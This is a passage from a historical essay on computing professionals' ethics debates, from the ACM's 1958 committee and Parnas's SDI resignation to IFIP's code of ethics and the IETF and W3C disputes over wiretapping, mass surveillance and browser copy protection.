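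*Instruments & Automation* refused outright. A few months earlier, its editor, Milton Aronson, had written to Berkeley that Macdonald's article was the most important feature to appear in print for a long time. He now explained that the publisher, not the editor, set the policy.

### The ACM's committee

In June 1958 the ACM's governing council authorised a committee on the duty of "computer people" to advance socially desirable uses of computers and help prevent undesirable ones. It had four members: Saul Gorn, who chaired it, Melvin Shader, Arvid Jacobson and Berkeley. They met three times that autumn. *Computers and Automation* (1961) reprinted their report, which concluded that a computer person cannot rightly do any of four things:

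- ignore the responsibilities that come with the work;
- delegate them, for example by following an employer's orders without considering whether they are moral;
- neglect to think about how the work might benefit or harm society;
- avoid choosing when responsibilities conflict.

Someone who disagrees with an order "must either argue the point or resign or both". The committee cited research into the causes of cancer as an obviously desirable use of computers, and Pickering's automatic war as an obviously undesirable one. It acknowledged that many uses fit neither description.

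Those were easy examples, and military computer people objected to the report. According to the magazine's editor in 1961, their position was that they were building armaments so that no rational enemy would dare to attack. A guidance engineer could therefore agree with the committee that it would be wrong to help exterminate millions of people, and say that his missiles were preventing that. The principle did not settle the real disagreement, which was over whether deterrence would work. The committee also told engineers to argue or resign but offered no help to those who did.

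The committee had decided not to propose an official ACM position. It asked for permission to publish and to continue on standby, and it asked for discussion in journals and forums at ACM meetings. Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer on the council, worried that some foreign governments might treat ACM publications differently, perhaps even in the mail, if they carried such material. The council accepted the report in March 1959 without committing itself to the contents, and voted down a motion to disband the committee.

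Computing conferences made some room for the subject. The organisers of one in San Francisco that month had invited papers on the responsibility of computers in society, and Frederick Wood, one of the first eight people to vote yes in Berkeley's poll, presented *The social responsibility of engineers and scientists* (Wood, 1959). He thought the central question in the quarrel in Berkeley's magazine was whether social institutions adapt too slowly to use new technology wisely. The ACM committee arranged two sessions at annual meetings, but by May 1961 it had produced no further report, and no employer or government was obliged to respond to anything it had said.

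### Vietnam, and a speech at a dinner

Berkeley held another ballot in March 1967, on computers and moral questions. This time 145 people voted, about a third as many as in 1958, and the magazine printed the views of 28. The turnout is weak evidence of how much practitioners cared, for the same reasons as before. By then the Vietnam War was dividing the profession along with the rest of the country.

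ACM members who opposed the war wanted the society to oppose it publicly. Others answered that they had joined a technical society, and that a majority should not speak about a war in everyone's name. This demand was harder to meet than the one in 1958, because a society can host an argument without taking a side, but a resolution commits even the people who voted against it. Still, the war's opponents could fairly say that years of hosting arguments had not changed military computing. The ACM didn't take a position on the war. Some of its critics organised separately as Computer People for Peace, which published a newsletter called *Interrupt* and campaigned at computing conferences.

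Berkeley spoke as a founder at the ACM's 25th anniversary dinner in 1972. He condemned colleagues whose work served the war, and some members walked out. A dinner speech was a poor forum for this because the people he accused could only listen or leave. In his own magazine, by contrast, he had always printed the other side. The speech made the disagreement impossible to overlook, but it's hard to find anything else it changed.

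### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Joseph Weizenbaum's colleagues responded in print to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out words from what a person typed and turning them into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. A group led by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby suggested that a computer system of this sort might treat several hundred patients an hour.

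Weizenbaum was appalled, and argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. They should not stand in for a therapist or a judge, he thought, because those roles require respect and understanding that come from having lived a human life. He also objected to research that has irreversible side effects and meets no pressing need, such as speech recognition, which he feared would make it cheap for governments to listen in on telephone calls.

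John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence and ran a laboratory at Stanford, called his review of Weizenbaum's book "An Unreasonable Book". He wrote that "both vehement and vague" moralising invites abuse by authorities, who can turn it against whatever research they dislike. The newsletter of the ACM's artificial intelligence group published the review with Weizenbaum's reply.

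Computing professionals disagreed about where a moral limit should apply. If some uses are wrong in themselves, a successful trial doesn't excuse computer therapy, and researchers should stop before running one. If a use is wrong only because of its results, researchers have to build the system before anyone can judge the use. Speech recognition has since given each side some support. It lets police and intelligence agencies search recorded calls, as Weizenbaum feared, but it also lets people who can't use their hands write and work, which is a more pressing need than he allowed for.

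Neither man changed his mind, and research on speech and artificial intelligence continued. But the exchange left a published argument with named opponents, which Berkeley's dinner speech had not. Weizenbaum's book became a standard text for teaching computer ethics.

### Software for a missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would use satellites, radars and new weapons to destroy Soviet warheads in flight, while computers tracked the warheads and assigned a weapon to each. In 1985 the office in charge of SDI invited David Parnas, a leading researcher on how to organise large programs, to join a panel on the system's computing, at $1,000 a day. He went to one meeting and resigned on 28 June.

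Unlike Wiener, Parnas didn't object to military work, and he had advised the US Navy for years. He resigned because he believed that nobody could ever trust the software. He explained why in eight short essays, which *American Scientist* published that autumn and the ACM's main journal reprinted in December. Several of his reasons build on one another:

- Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and assume that it behaves similarly under the loads in between. They can't assume this about software, where one wrong symbol can change everything. A program with just 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a thousand trillion combinations, and at a million tests a second it would take some 36 years to try them all.
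- In practice, programmers make large systems dependable by using them and fixing what goes wrong. The first full use of SDI would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could fix anything.
- The designers wouldn't know beforehand what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, and the enemy would be trying to fool them.
- A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. It can't show that the specification is right, and here nobody knew enough to write a correct one.

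In October 1985 MIT's computer science laboratory held a public debate on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Weizenbaum spoke against the project. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, and Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology defended it.

The defenders' main technical answer was to decentralise. If each group of weapons could fight largely on its own, a failure in one wouldn't bring down the rest, and engineers could test the groups separately. In its report that December, the panel recommended such designs and criticised earlier plans that depended on tight central control. Supporters also cited the telephone network as an enormous computer system that works well. Parnas replied that telephone engineers could learn from millions of calls a day and faced no enemy. He also doubted that the parts of a missile defence could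 be as independent as the panel hoped, since they would need to share information about what they were tracking.

Whether the shield could work depended largely on its goal. If it stopped 99 percent of 10,000 warheads, 100 would still get through, enough to destroy the largest American cities. Such a shield could hardly make nuclear weapons obsolete, as Reagan had promised. It might still deter an attack, because the attacker couldn't know which warheads would arrive, and many supporters had this more modest goal in mind. Parnas answered that if Americans couldn't trust the shield, they would keep their missiles, the Soviet Union would build more, and the project would have failed to keep Reagan's promise.

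Parnas also wrote that some of his colleagues shared his doubts in private but expected the government to spend the money anyway, and thought it might as well pay for good computer science. Their reasoning resembles that of the Dutch engineers who said that the need for money left little room for principles. It has some basis, since SDI did pay for research with other uses. But an expert who reasons this way misleads the public, because voters will assume that a scientist on the panel thinks the shield can work.

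Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) co-sponsored the MIT debate. The group had begun in 1981 as an electronic mailing list among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, and became a formal organisation in 1983. Its founders had much the same fear as Pickering, and newer evidence for it. In November 1979 data from a training exercise had appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip had produced more false warnings. CPSR supplied speakers and briefing papers. It could criticise a weapons project without first winning a vote of the whole profession, the step that had stopped the ACM's war opponents, but it spoke only for its members.

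The debate put software on the official agenda. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that there was a significant chance the shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Congress kept funding the programme, though usually with less than the president requested. Later governments settled for defence against smaller attacks, and the Clinton administration renamed the programme's office in 1993. The end of the Cold War and the cost of space weapons probably contributed more to this shift than Parnas did, though it's difficult to separate their effects from his.

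Parnas suffered little for speaking out. He was a professor at a Canadian university, the panel was a sideline, and he could afford to give up the fee. Most of the employees who have protested against their own companies' military contracts since 2018 were not in that position. CPSR moved on to privacy and electronic voting, and dissolved in 2013.

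## Can professional societies keep a permanent place for debate?

The debates over military computing mostly grew out of particular controversies, and the committee that the ACM set up to continue one of them soon became inactive. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members are national computing societies, wanted each society to keep a lasting "space for discussion", where practitioners could argue about ethical questions whether or not there was a scandal. IFIP proposed this after failing to agree on a code of ethics.

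### The world code that IFIP didn't adopt

In 1988 Harold Sackman, who chaired IFIP's committee on computers and society, set out to create one code of ethics for the whole federation. The subject was getting public attention at the time. That February, newspapers reported that two computer science students in Amsterdam had taken an oath, when they received their master's degrees, to work only in the service of mankind.

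Sackman had a draft by 1990. Holvast (1996), in *Codes of Ethics*, collects the objections to it:

- It was too detailed, and repeated what property, telecommunications and criminal law already covered.
- A detailed code would be hard to adapt in a field that changes quickly.
- Sackman had prepared it with a questionnaire, and the Finnish scholar Marja Vehviläinen thought the result favoured European professors and researchers.
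- Richard Sizer, of the British Computer Society, asked who was supposed to subscribe to it, since IFIP's members are almost all societies rather than people.

A shorter draft could have answered the first two objections, and a wider survey might have answered the third. Sizer's objection was harder to answer, because IFIP has no authority over a programmer who belongs to the Dutch society or to none.

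Jacques Berleur, a Belgian computer scientist who led much of IFIP's later work on ethics, describes the debate as turbulent. According to his *Key Issues in IFIP-SIG9.2.2 Approaches to Ethics of Computing* (2003), the federation's General Assembly concluded in 1992 that it was too early for an international code and asked a task group to recommend what to do instead.

### What thirty codes had in common

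The group first compared existing codes. It found 24 in 15 member societies and added six from other professional bodies. According to IFIP (1996), 26 codes mention integrity, 23 a duty to inform the people involved, and 22 confidentiality. Eleven mention respect for the prestige of the profession, and ten mention respect for the interests or rights of the public. Nine provide for sanctions, and only one code mentions the courage of one's convictions.

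*World-Wide CHI* (Karat and Karat, 1997) reprinted a summary by Jack Rosenfeld, the editor of IFIP's newsletter, who thought that most of the clauses in the 30 codes would suit any profession. He found nothing about computer viruses in any of them.

The task group also noticed that two of the most popular duties, keeping information private and informing people with an interest in it, can conflict. A supermarket that sends a suspected thief's photograph to the shop next door informs an interested party but also gives away personal data. IFIP advised that "some balance has to be found", but people can't work out that balance from a list of duties, so they have to argue about it.

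Nearly all the codes covered the same five broad topics, such as honesty and respect for others. This may not show that a world code was possible, because Berleur points out in *Ethical Questions on the Governance of the Internet* that all the societies compared, except the Italian and German ones, came from countries with close ties to Britain. The comparison also left out more than half of IFIP's roughly fifty members of various kinds.

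### Discussion instead of a code

IFIP's General Assembly endorsed the task group's recommendations in Hamburg on 6 September 1994. In its resolution, the assembly described an "ongoing discussion process" within and between member societies as essential to any framework on ethics. It also made the task group a standing special interest group. Member societies would write their own codes if they wanted them, and IFIP would promote spaces for discussion.

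IFIP suggested that its newsletter could print case studies and invite members to send in their answers, and that its president could chair a forum on conflicting codes, so that restrictions in one country didn't put people in another at a disadvantage. It also offered advice for joint projects between professionals from countries with very different codes.

One reason Berleur gives for preferring discussion is that many member societies feared a single code would hide their cultural and legal differences and impose the approach of an already dominant culture. The task group also drew on Habermas's procedural ethics.

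The special interest group added a more practical argument ten years later. In *Criteria and Procedures for Developing Codes of Ethics or of Conduct*, Berleur, Duquenoy and colleagues (2004) thought that people are more likely to honour a code if they had a say in it. They wanted discussion to happen "at the level where the questions are raised and may be solved". They opposed international codes, which they expected to be minimalist and to influence no one.

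The argument about levels works well for the shop camera if the company sells it in one country. Engineers there know the local privacy law and can discuss what a shop is allowed to do. It works less well if the company ships the same default settings to twenty countries, because the national discussions may reach different answers and the company can design for the most lenient one. Discussion also does not get rid of dominant cultures, because people who write good English and have an employer who pays for travel will probably do much of the talking in any international forum.

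### A committee to look after the discussion

By 2008 the spaces for discussion were still mostly a plan. Berleur, Burmeister and colleagues (2008), in *Ethics of Computing Committees*, proposed that each society set up an ethics committee, which could provide a home for them. They admitted that "very few" societies had one. They offered a list of things to decide rather than a finished design:

- Average members may not know or care enough about ethics to take part fully, while a committee made up entirely of experts may be biased. The authors therefore suggest a mixture of lay members and specialists from different fields.
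- The society has to decide whether to let in outsiders, including people who use the systems, and whether to make the committee's work public.
- Someone has to settle which body the committee answers to, and whether it needs a mandate from the society's board.
- The committee can decide by vote, by consensus or after discussion, and can consult ministries, universities and companies first.
- It needs some way to give feedback to the institutions that an issue affects.

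The paper proposed keeping this committee separate from the one that punishes members. It called the committee a "watchdog" and an "early warning system", and said it should help people raise ethical questions well rather than answer for them. If one of the camera engineers asked whether to build a shared list of faces, the committee might ask her who could remove a face and whether people would ever find out they were on the list. She might reasonably want more than questions, especially if her manager expected a decision by Friday.

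The paper also asks what legal protection an engineer would have if she followed the committee's advice, but it doesn't propose any. The ACM's committee left a similar gap in 1958, when it told engineers to argue or resign.

### Australia and Germany

Members of IFIP's special interest group described how the ACM and the Australian, British, Finnish and German societies handled ethics. They volunteered these examples, so the five societies were probably doing better than most. The Australian and German accounts, which Berleur and colleagues published together, are very different.

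The Australian Computer Society set up an ethics task force in 1999. It surveyed 1,000 members, got 333 replies, published the results and then did very little. In 2003 the society replaced it with a permanent committee that had written terms of reference and a budget. This committee revised the society's code with help from focus groups in every branch, and from late 2004 it arranged a regular ethics column in the society's magazine.

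A separate disciplinary committee could reprimand or expel members who broke the society's rules. Its hearing panels had to include people from outside the society, and it published its decisions without names. Members couldn't avoid a case by resigning. But Australians don't have to join the society to work in computing, so an expelled member could keep their job.

The society had a practical reason to go to this trouble. The Australian Council of Professions had recognised its members as professionals in 1999, alongside doctors and lawyers, and the council requires a code that members must answer to. A society that wants such recognition will fund an ethics committee, though it may care more about having a code than about encouraging debate.

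The German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, GI) adopted ethical guidelines in 1994 and revised them in 2004. It published them in its magazine, but few members noticed or used them. The society had no body that could hear complaints and punish anyone, so some members thought the guidelines too weak. It offered to mediate conflicts, but the people who asked for mediation were already suing each other and were tired of waiting for the courts.

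The German working group on ethics then prepared a special issue of the magazine, with articles by philosophers as well as computer scientists. The magazine published only one of them, in an ordinary issue. In the dispute that followed, many active members resigned and the group nearly broke up. Don Gotterbarn, who described the ACM's committee for the same publication, recommended that every ethics committee have a regular place in its society's publications. The Australians already had one, and the Germans later got a column of short cases for readers to argue about.

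### The group that left, and the guidelines that followed

German practitioners had started a separate forum ten years before the society adopted its guidelines. In the early 1980s NATO was preparing to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany, and millions of people protested. Coy (2018) recalls in *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?* that the GI's board declared that ethical questions in computing were not its business. Critics responded by founding the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility, known as FIfF, in Bonn on 2 June 1984.

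FIfF's founders modelled it on Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the American group that later opposed Reagan's missile shield. Joseph Weizenbaum came to the founding meeting as one of the American group's representatives (Streibl, 2009, *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V*). FIfF set out to investigate and criticise the military use of computing and to propose alternatives. It soon also took up surveillance and job losses, and it has held conferences and published a newsletter or journal ever since. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a radio station broadcast a discussion of computing and war live from FIfF's annual conference, with David Parnas on the panel.

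Like its American model, FIfF could take sides freely, but it risked attracting only people who already agreed. It partly avoided this because nearly all its members also belonged to the GI and stayed in it after the split. In 1987 the GI set up a group on computing and responsibility, whose work led to the 1994 guidelines. Coy, who belongs to both organisations, says that most of the GI's present ethics group are also in FIfF. FIfF's founders therefore supplied much of the debate inside the GI, which had earlier turned the subject down.

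The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) revised its guidelines again in 2018, after an online discussion that drew 150 contributions. According to the preamble, the guidelines are meant to make moral conflicts at work a subject of "shared reflection and action", and there can be no final instructions or rigid rules for doing the right thing (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2018). Under the guidelines, members should stand up for human dignity even where a contract conflicts with it, and in justified exceptional cases this can include telling the public about abuses.

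One of the 2018 articles applies directly to the shop camera. Under it, members are to work towards giving the people affected by a system a suitable part in its design, especially when the system can monitor or control them. The earlier version covered only members in leading positions, who were not to help introduce instruments of control unless the people to be controlled took part. The 2018 article applies to every member but is weaker, because an engineer could satisfy it by suggesting a meeting with shoppers even if her company then refused to hold one.

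### A common code after all

IFIP eventually adopted a code for its whole membership, taking most of the text from the ACM. The ACM had itself been hesitant about codes. In 1966 it adopted guidelines with no means of enforcement, partly because some members worried that policing a professional standard might endanger its tax status as a scientific society. It passed a stricter code in 1974 but took until 1978 to agree on how to enforce it. In 1992 it went back to a code meant mainly to educate people and help them make decisions.

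The ACM kept its 1992 code until 2018, though the web, smartphones and machine learning arrived in the meantime. Gotterbarn led the revision. The ACM published drafts for comment, and IFIP members were among those who responded. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* describes a two-year process with extensive input from practitioners around the world.

According to *IFIP Code of Ethics* (Kreps, 2021), David Kreps, who by then held Sackman's old post, thought IFIP could simply use the new ACM code. A small group that included Gotterbarn adapted it, consulted the member societies and wrote a new prologue. The General Assembly adopted the result in an online meeting on 24 September 2020, 32 years after Sackman started.

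One argument for a common code was that too many codes already existed. Moira de Roche, a member of the group, told IT-Online, a South African news site, that there were more than 170 codes of ethics, at least 70 of them about artificial intelligence, so people could choose whichever suited them best. This is a fair argument against leaving everything to local discussion, and it applies to the company that designs its camera for the most lenient country.

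IFIP avoided Sizer's objection by making the code optional for national societies, which can adopt it, borrow parts of it or refer to it. The code is compulsory only for people who serve on the General Assembly or hold office in IFIP, though people who join IFIP's committees and working groups also agree to follow it.

The cultural objection has had a weaker answer. According to the prologue, practitioners in different countries have more in common than they think. As evidence that societies agreed, Kreps quotes endorsements from Finland, Britain and the ACM. The Finnish society's ethics group had gone through the text line by line and judged it "culture independent". But the ACM's endorsement doesn't count for much, because the code was largely its own, and critics had not expected much trouble in Finland or Britain. However, societies in Japan, South Africa and the Netherlands were also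 planning to adopt all or part of the code, according to CIPS's *IFIP Launches Global Code of Ethics for ICT Sector*.

Kreps gives Berleur special credit for IFIP's code, although Berleur's group had argued in 2004 that international codes would influence nobody. The group had also warned that a society can't just copy an existing code and expect its members to find it convincing. The South African society came close to doing that when its board resolved to use IFIP's text, with permission, under the society's own name (IITPSA, 2021).

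### Does a code end the argument?

A code of ethics can be a way of avoiding debate. A company can announce that it follows the IFIP code and discuss the matter no further, much as it could point to a lively staff forum. Berleur and colleagues found in 2004 that some codes paid only "lip service" to self-regulation and mainly protected the organisations that had written them.

But an engineer can also use a code to start an argument that would otherwise be hard to start. Under the IFIP code, people who intentionally build harm into a system must make sure the harm is ethically justified. The camera is meant to get people on a list stopped at the door, so an engineer can ask her product manager who has justified this, and how. Asking about a published standard is easier than announcing that she dislikes the product. The manager may have a good answer, such as a record of assaults on staff,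 which they can then discuss. The code's preamble recommends open discussion of ethical issues as a way to keep decisions accountable.

This only works if engineers know the code and think of it at the right moment. The German society found that few of its members used the guidelines. In an experiment, showing practitioners the ACM code made no noticeable difference to their decisions.

Codes of ethics seem to produce the most debate while people are writing them. The Australian focus groups, the 150 German contributions and the ACM's worldwide consultation were all part of revisions. Once a society adopts a code, the next occasion for debate is the next revision, which came 14 years later for the Germans and 26 years later for the ACM. A society that wants continuous debate needs something more frequent, such as a magazine column or an annual meeting.

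Sanctions make a permanent place for debate harder to arrange. Berleur and colleagues insisted in 2004 that a code has no value to the public unless a society can punish people who break it. That is reasonable if the aim is to reassure the public, but an engineer who could lose her membership over a bad decision has a reason not to describe it to colleagues. Berleur and colleagues later proposed separating the ethics committee from the disciplinary one, which reduces the problem. However, Gotterbarn thought a similar division at the ACM made its ethics committee seem less important.

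### Which forums are still active?

FIfF has the clearest recent record. For its 40th anniversary it published a memorandum on computing and armament, *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, which discusses the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Its journal, FIfF-Kommunikation (2024), announced a conference on sustainable computing. The group's page on a donation site, *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*, was still online in April 2026 and listed about 700 members.

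IFIP is active as an organisation, and in October 2025 it issued a code of conduct for its own officials, from the president to the officers of its working groups (IFIP, 2025). The code doesn't give anyone else a place to argue about harm. It's much harder to find a national ethics committee of the kind IFIP recommended that held a debate in 2025 or 2026 and left a public record. Some committees may well meet in private, where members can get advice but the public can't follow the argument.

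## Does debate change technical standards?

Standards bodies discuss harms and make decisions about products, while most forums set up by computing societies can only discuss harms. A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different companies work together, so that one company's phone can load a page from another's server. If camera companies wanted shops to exchange lists of suspected thieves, they would need a common file format, and the engineers who wrote it could require an expiry date for every face listed. Companies that followed the standard would build in that limit even if their own engineers had never discussed it.

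### How the IETF decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that move data across the internet. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group's email list for free, read the archive and object to a draft. When the chairs judge that the group has agreed, the rest of the IETF gets a last chance to comment, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of senior engineers, decides whether to approve the document. The IETF publishes approved documents as RFCs ("Requests for Comments"). Some RFCs set standards or recommend practices, and others only supply information.

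In 1992 the internet pioneer Dave Clark told an IETF meeting that its participants reject "kings, presidents and voting" and believe in "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a chair judging rough consensus should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. Suppose 100 people approve a protocol and five say it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no rough consensus. If the group properly considers the problem and decides that fixing it isn't worthwhile, the chair can go ahead even if the five still object. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to find out where to start the discussion, without treating the hum as a vote.

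In principle, a single engineer who spots a danger can therefore hold up a hundred colleagues. But much depends on the chair, who decides whether an objection has been properly answered, though objectors can appeal that decision. Resnick also admitted that many groups had started to let the majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

### Wiretapping

In the late 1990s, telephone calls began moving onto the internet. Many countries required telephone equipment to have built-in wiretapping, and engineers in a working group on internet telephony asked whether their new protocol should support it. The IESG thought the whole IETF should answer, and on 11 October 1999 it opened a public mailing list called Raven.

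In the announcement, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (IESG, 1999), the IESG put questions to both sides. It asked whether engineers who had promised secure protocols should deliberately add a security hole, and whether an international body should follow national laws that might change several times during the life of the equipment. It also asked whether another body would do the work if the IETF refused, less securely and without a reliable record of who had listened. The last question was whether it should matter that participants' employers might need wiretapping to sell their products.

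Close to 500 people subscribed, and about 50 of them wrote at least one message. The debate lasted four months and ran to thousands of messages, according to a *Wired* report in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and governments' policies*. At a meeting in Washington that November, 29 people spoke. Some said governments had no right to wiretap. Others said somebody would build the feature anyway, so the people who had developed the technology should do it. Many spoke against the idea and few strongly in favour, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

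The IETF (2000) published its answer the following May as RFC 2804, and the answer was no. It would not consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards. It thought that bodies within a single legal system were better placed to meet that system's laws, and it also had a security argument:

1. A wiretap has to work without the people on the call noticing.
2. The equipment must therefore contain a function that can pass on their conversation without alerting them.
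3. Equipment with such a function can guarantee privacy only while nobody uses it.
4. The function also makes the equipment more complex, and complex systems tend to have more security flaws.
5. So the function makes a system less secure even when nobody is listening.

The IETF took no moral position on wiretapping, because participants didn't agree on one and because engineers can't tell from network traffic whether an act is moral. Its neutrality allowed people who disagreed about police powers to support the same refusal. The IETF's argument proves that a wiretap function has drawbacks, but it can't prove that they outweigh the benefit of catching a kidnapper. The IETF partly avoided that comparison by pointing out that police could already tap unencrypted traffic with ordinary network tools.

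It also warned that people would use wiretapping tools in ways their designers hadn't intended. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

The refusal kept wiretapping out of IETF standards but not out of networks. In 2004 the equipment maker Cisco published its own interception design as an informational RFC, with an IESG note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs were vendor-specific. Fred Baker, who co-wrote the design, had chaired the IETF when it refused. Publishing it was consistent with RFC 2804, which had asked companies to describe such mechanisms openly so that others could check them. In 2005 the US telephone regulator extended its wiretapping rules to broadband and many internet telephone services.

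### Mass surveillance

On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described secret court orders, taps on communication lines and the collection of records on who contacted whom. In *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, Farrell, Badii and colleagues recall that the scale of the surveillance alarmed internet engineers, many of whom had thought watching everyone would cost too much.

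The IETF opened a mailing list in August and held a crowded session on "hardening the Internet" in November. A workshop in London the next spring drew 150 engineers and had a waiting list. When the IESG asked for final comments on a short policy document, people sent more than 1,000 emails. Most agreed with its message, but some didn't want the IETF to write that message into its rules.

The document became RFC 7258 in May 2014. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines an attack as behaviour that defeats what the people communicating intend, without their agreement. On this definition the watcher's motives don't matter. A criminal, an advertiser and a government agency can all collect the same traffic in the same way, so engineers can't build a protocol that stops the criminal and lets a well-meaning agency through. In 2000 the IETF had stayed neutral for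 much the same reason, that no one can detect morality on a wire, but it now treated this as a reason to defend against everyone.

Under RFC 7258, protocol designers need a good answer if asked whether mass monitoring is relevant to their protocol and how they have dealt with it. But Farrell and Tschofenig, who wrote the policy, accept that network managers must monitor some traffic and that spam filters must read mail. They also point out that the IETF can't make anyone use its standards.

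An example helps explain some of the protocol changes that followed. Suppose someone in a café used a laptop to visit a clinic's website in 2013. A person watching the café's network could usually learn the clinic's name at three moments. The laptop first sent an unencrypted request for the site's address to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. If the site used encryption, the laptop then opened a connection with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, and its first message included the site's name unencrypted. The server replied with a certificate that also contained the name.

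TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, encrypts the server's certificate. It also drops an older key exchange method that let a spy who had stored the traffic read all of it after stealing the server's private key. DNS over TLS and DNS over HTTPS encrypt the lookup. Encrypted Client Hello hides the site's name in the first message with a key that the laptop gets through DNS, so it does little good if the laptop still sends its lookup unencrypted. The watcher can still see the server's numerical address, which identifies the clinic unless many sites share that address.

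Not all of this resulted from the debate. The IETF started work on TLS 1.3 mainly because researchers had found ways to attack earlier versions, though Farrell and colleagues call the extra encryption at the start of a connection a fairly direct result of Snowden's disclosures. Projects outside the IETF did much to get websites and mail servers to use encryption. It also took a leak to provoke the discussion. But the discussion produced a rule that many working groups have since cited to justify extra work on privacy.

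Some network operators resisted the changes. In 2016 a banking group asked the TLS engineers to keep the older key method, because banks used it to inspect traffic inside their own networks. The engineers refused, and in 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of TLS that allows such inspection. The changes weakened the IETF's reassurance from 2000, since police now find much less unencrypted traffic to tap.

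### Copy protection in browsers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers. In 2017 it had more than 400 member organisations, and its director was Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web.

Film companies wanted browsers to support digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what viewers can do with a film. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) would replace the plug-ins people had needed for this, some of which had serious security flaws. When a browser receives an encrypted film, a "content decryption module" in the browser or device produces a licence request. The website's code sends the request to a licence server and passes the reply back to the module, which unlocks the film. EME standardises these exchanges but lets the company that makes the module decide how it works, and the module is usually closed software.

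In April 2013 several internet freedom groups asked W3C to reject EME. Defective by Design's *Keep DRM out of Web standards* (2013) cites a petition against EME with more than 15,000 signatures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected formally as a W3C member. Berners-Lee overrode the objection and ruled that playing protected films was a proper subject for W3C.

EFF later told W3C members that its main problem with DRM was "legal, not technical". American law forbids breaking DRM even for a lawful purpose, and many other countries have similar laws. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a decryption module might therefore be sued for describing it. EFF offered to drop its opposition to EME if members promised not to use these laws against security researchers or makers of compatible products, though members could still sue for copyright infringement. EFF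 modelled the promise on W3C's patent policy, under which members agree not to enforce certain patents against people who follow W3C standards.

W3C members discussed this covenant for months. According to W3C, a large majority didn't want it. In its later appeal, EFF (2017) complained that W3C had never put the question to its membership. Outsiders can't easily check either account, because the discussions were confidential.

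Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) records his answers to seven objections. He responded to the objection about users' safety by having the editors gather the rules for decryption modules into one section, including a ban on network connections outside the browser's control. He supported the aim of the covenant but wouldn't let a minority of members block work that W3C had agreed to do. He was "in total agreement" with people who worried about archiving films, but ruled the issue out of scope because it was a problem with copyright law and DRM. Months earlier, in W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), he had separated his technical case for EME as director from his personal criticism of DRM.

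EFF made the first appeal in W3C's history against a director's decision. It argued that the promised benefits depended on the covenant. For example, software could scan every film on Netflix for flashing lights that might trigger a seizure, but it would have to bypass the DRM.

In the vote that September, 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained (W3C, 2017). The supporters were 65 percent of those who took a side, but fewer than half of all members voted. EFF had asked for a poll on the covenant, but the ballot was on the director's decision. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

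In W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, chief executive Jeff Jaffe writes that critics improved the security, privacy and accessibility of the Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) specification. Rejecting EME would probably not have kept it out of browsers. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"* notes that EME's key editors worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix, and that browsers had adopted the specification before the vote.

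### Why the critics did better at the IETF

| | Wiretapping | Mass surveillance | Copy protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part? | Anyone, by email or at a meeting | Anyone, by email or at a meeting | Anyone could comment, but only member organisations could vote |
| Who paid the participants? | Mostly their employers, some of which sold telephone equipment | Mostly their employers, some of which collected data on users | Mostly member organisations, including browser and film companies |
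| Could engineers state the harm as a technical requirement? | Yes: add no hidden function for listening | Mostly: reveal less to anyone watching the network | Partly: they could restrict the module, but not lawsuits |
| Who had the final decision? | The IESG and a sister board | The IESG, after a call for comments | Berners-Lee, subject to a members' vote |

Critics did best when they could describe the harm as a design flaw. Engineers know how to fix such flaws, for example by leaving out a listening function or encrypting a name. The covenant asked companies to give up a legal power, and no change to a specification could achieve that. But W3C's patent policy shows that a standards body can require legal promises when enough members agree to them, so W3C could in principle have required the covenant.

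Employers' interests mattered too. After resigning, EFF claimed that representatives of many members had privately called EME a terrible idea and wished their employers were on the other side. EFF was a party to the dispute and named nobody, but David Parnas had described similar private doubts among scientists who worked on Reagan's missile shield. In the Raven debate, by contrast, participants refused a feature that some of their employers might have wanted, but the refusal did those companies little harm because they could still build wiretapping into their products.

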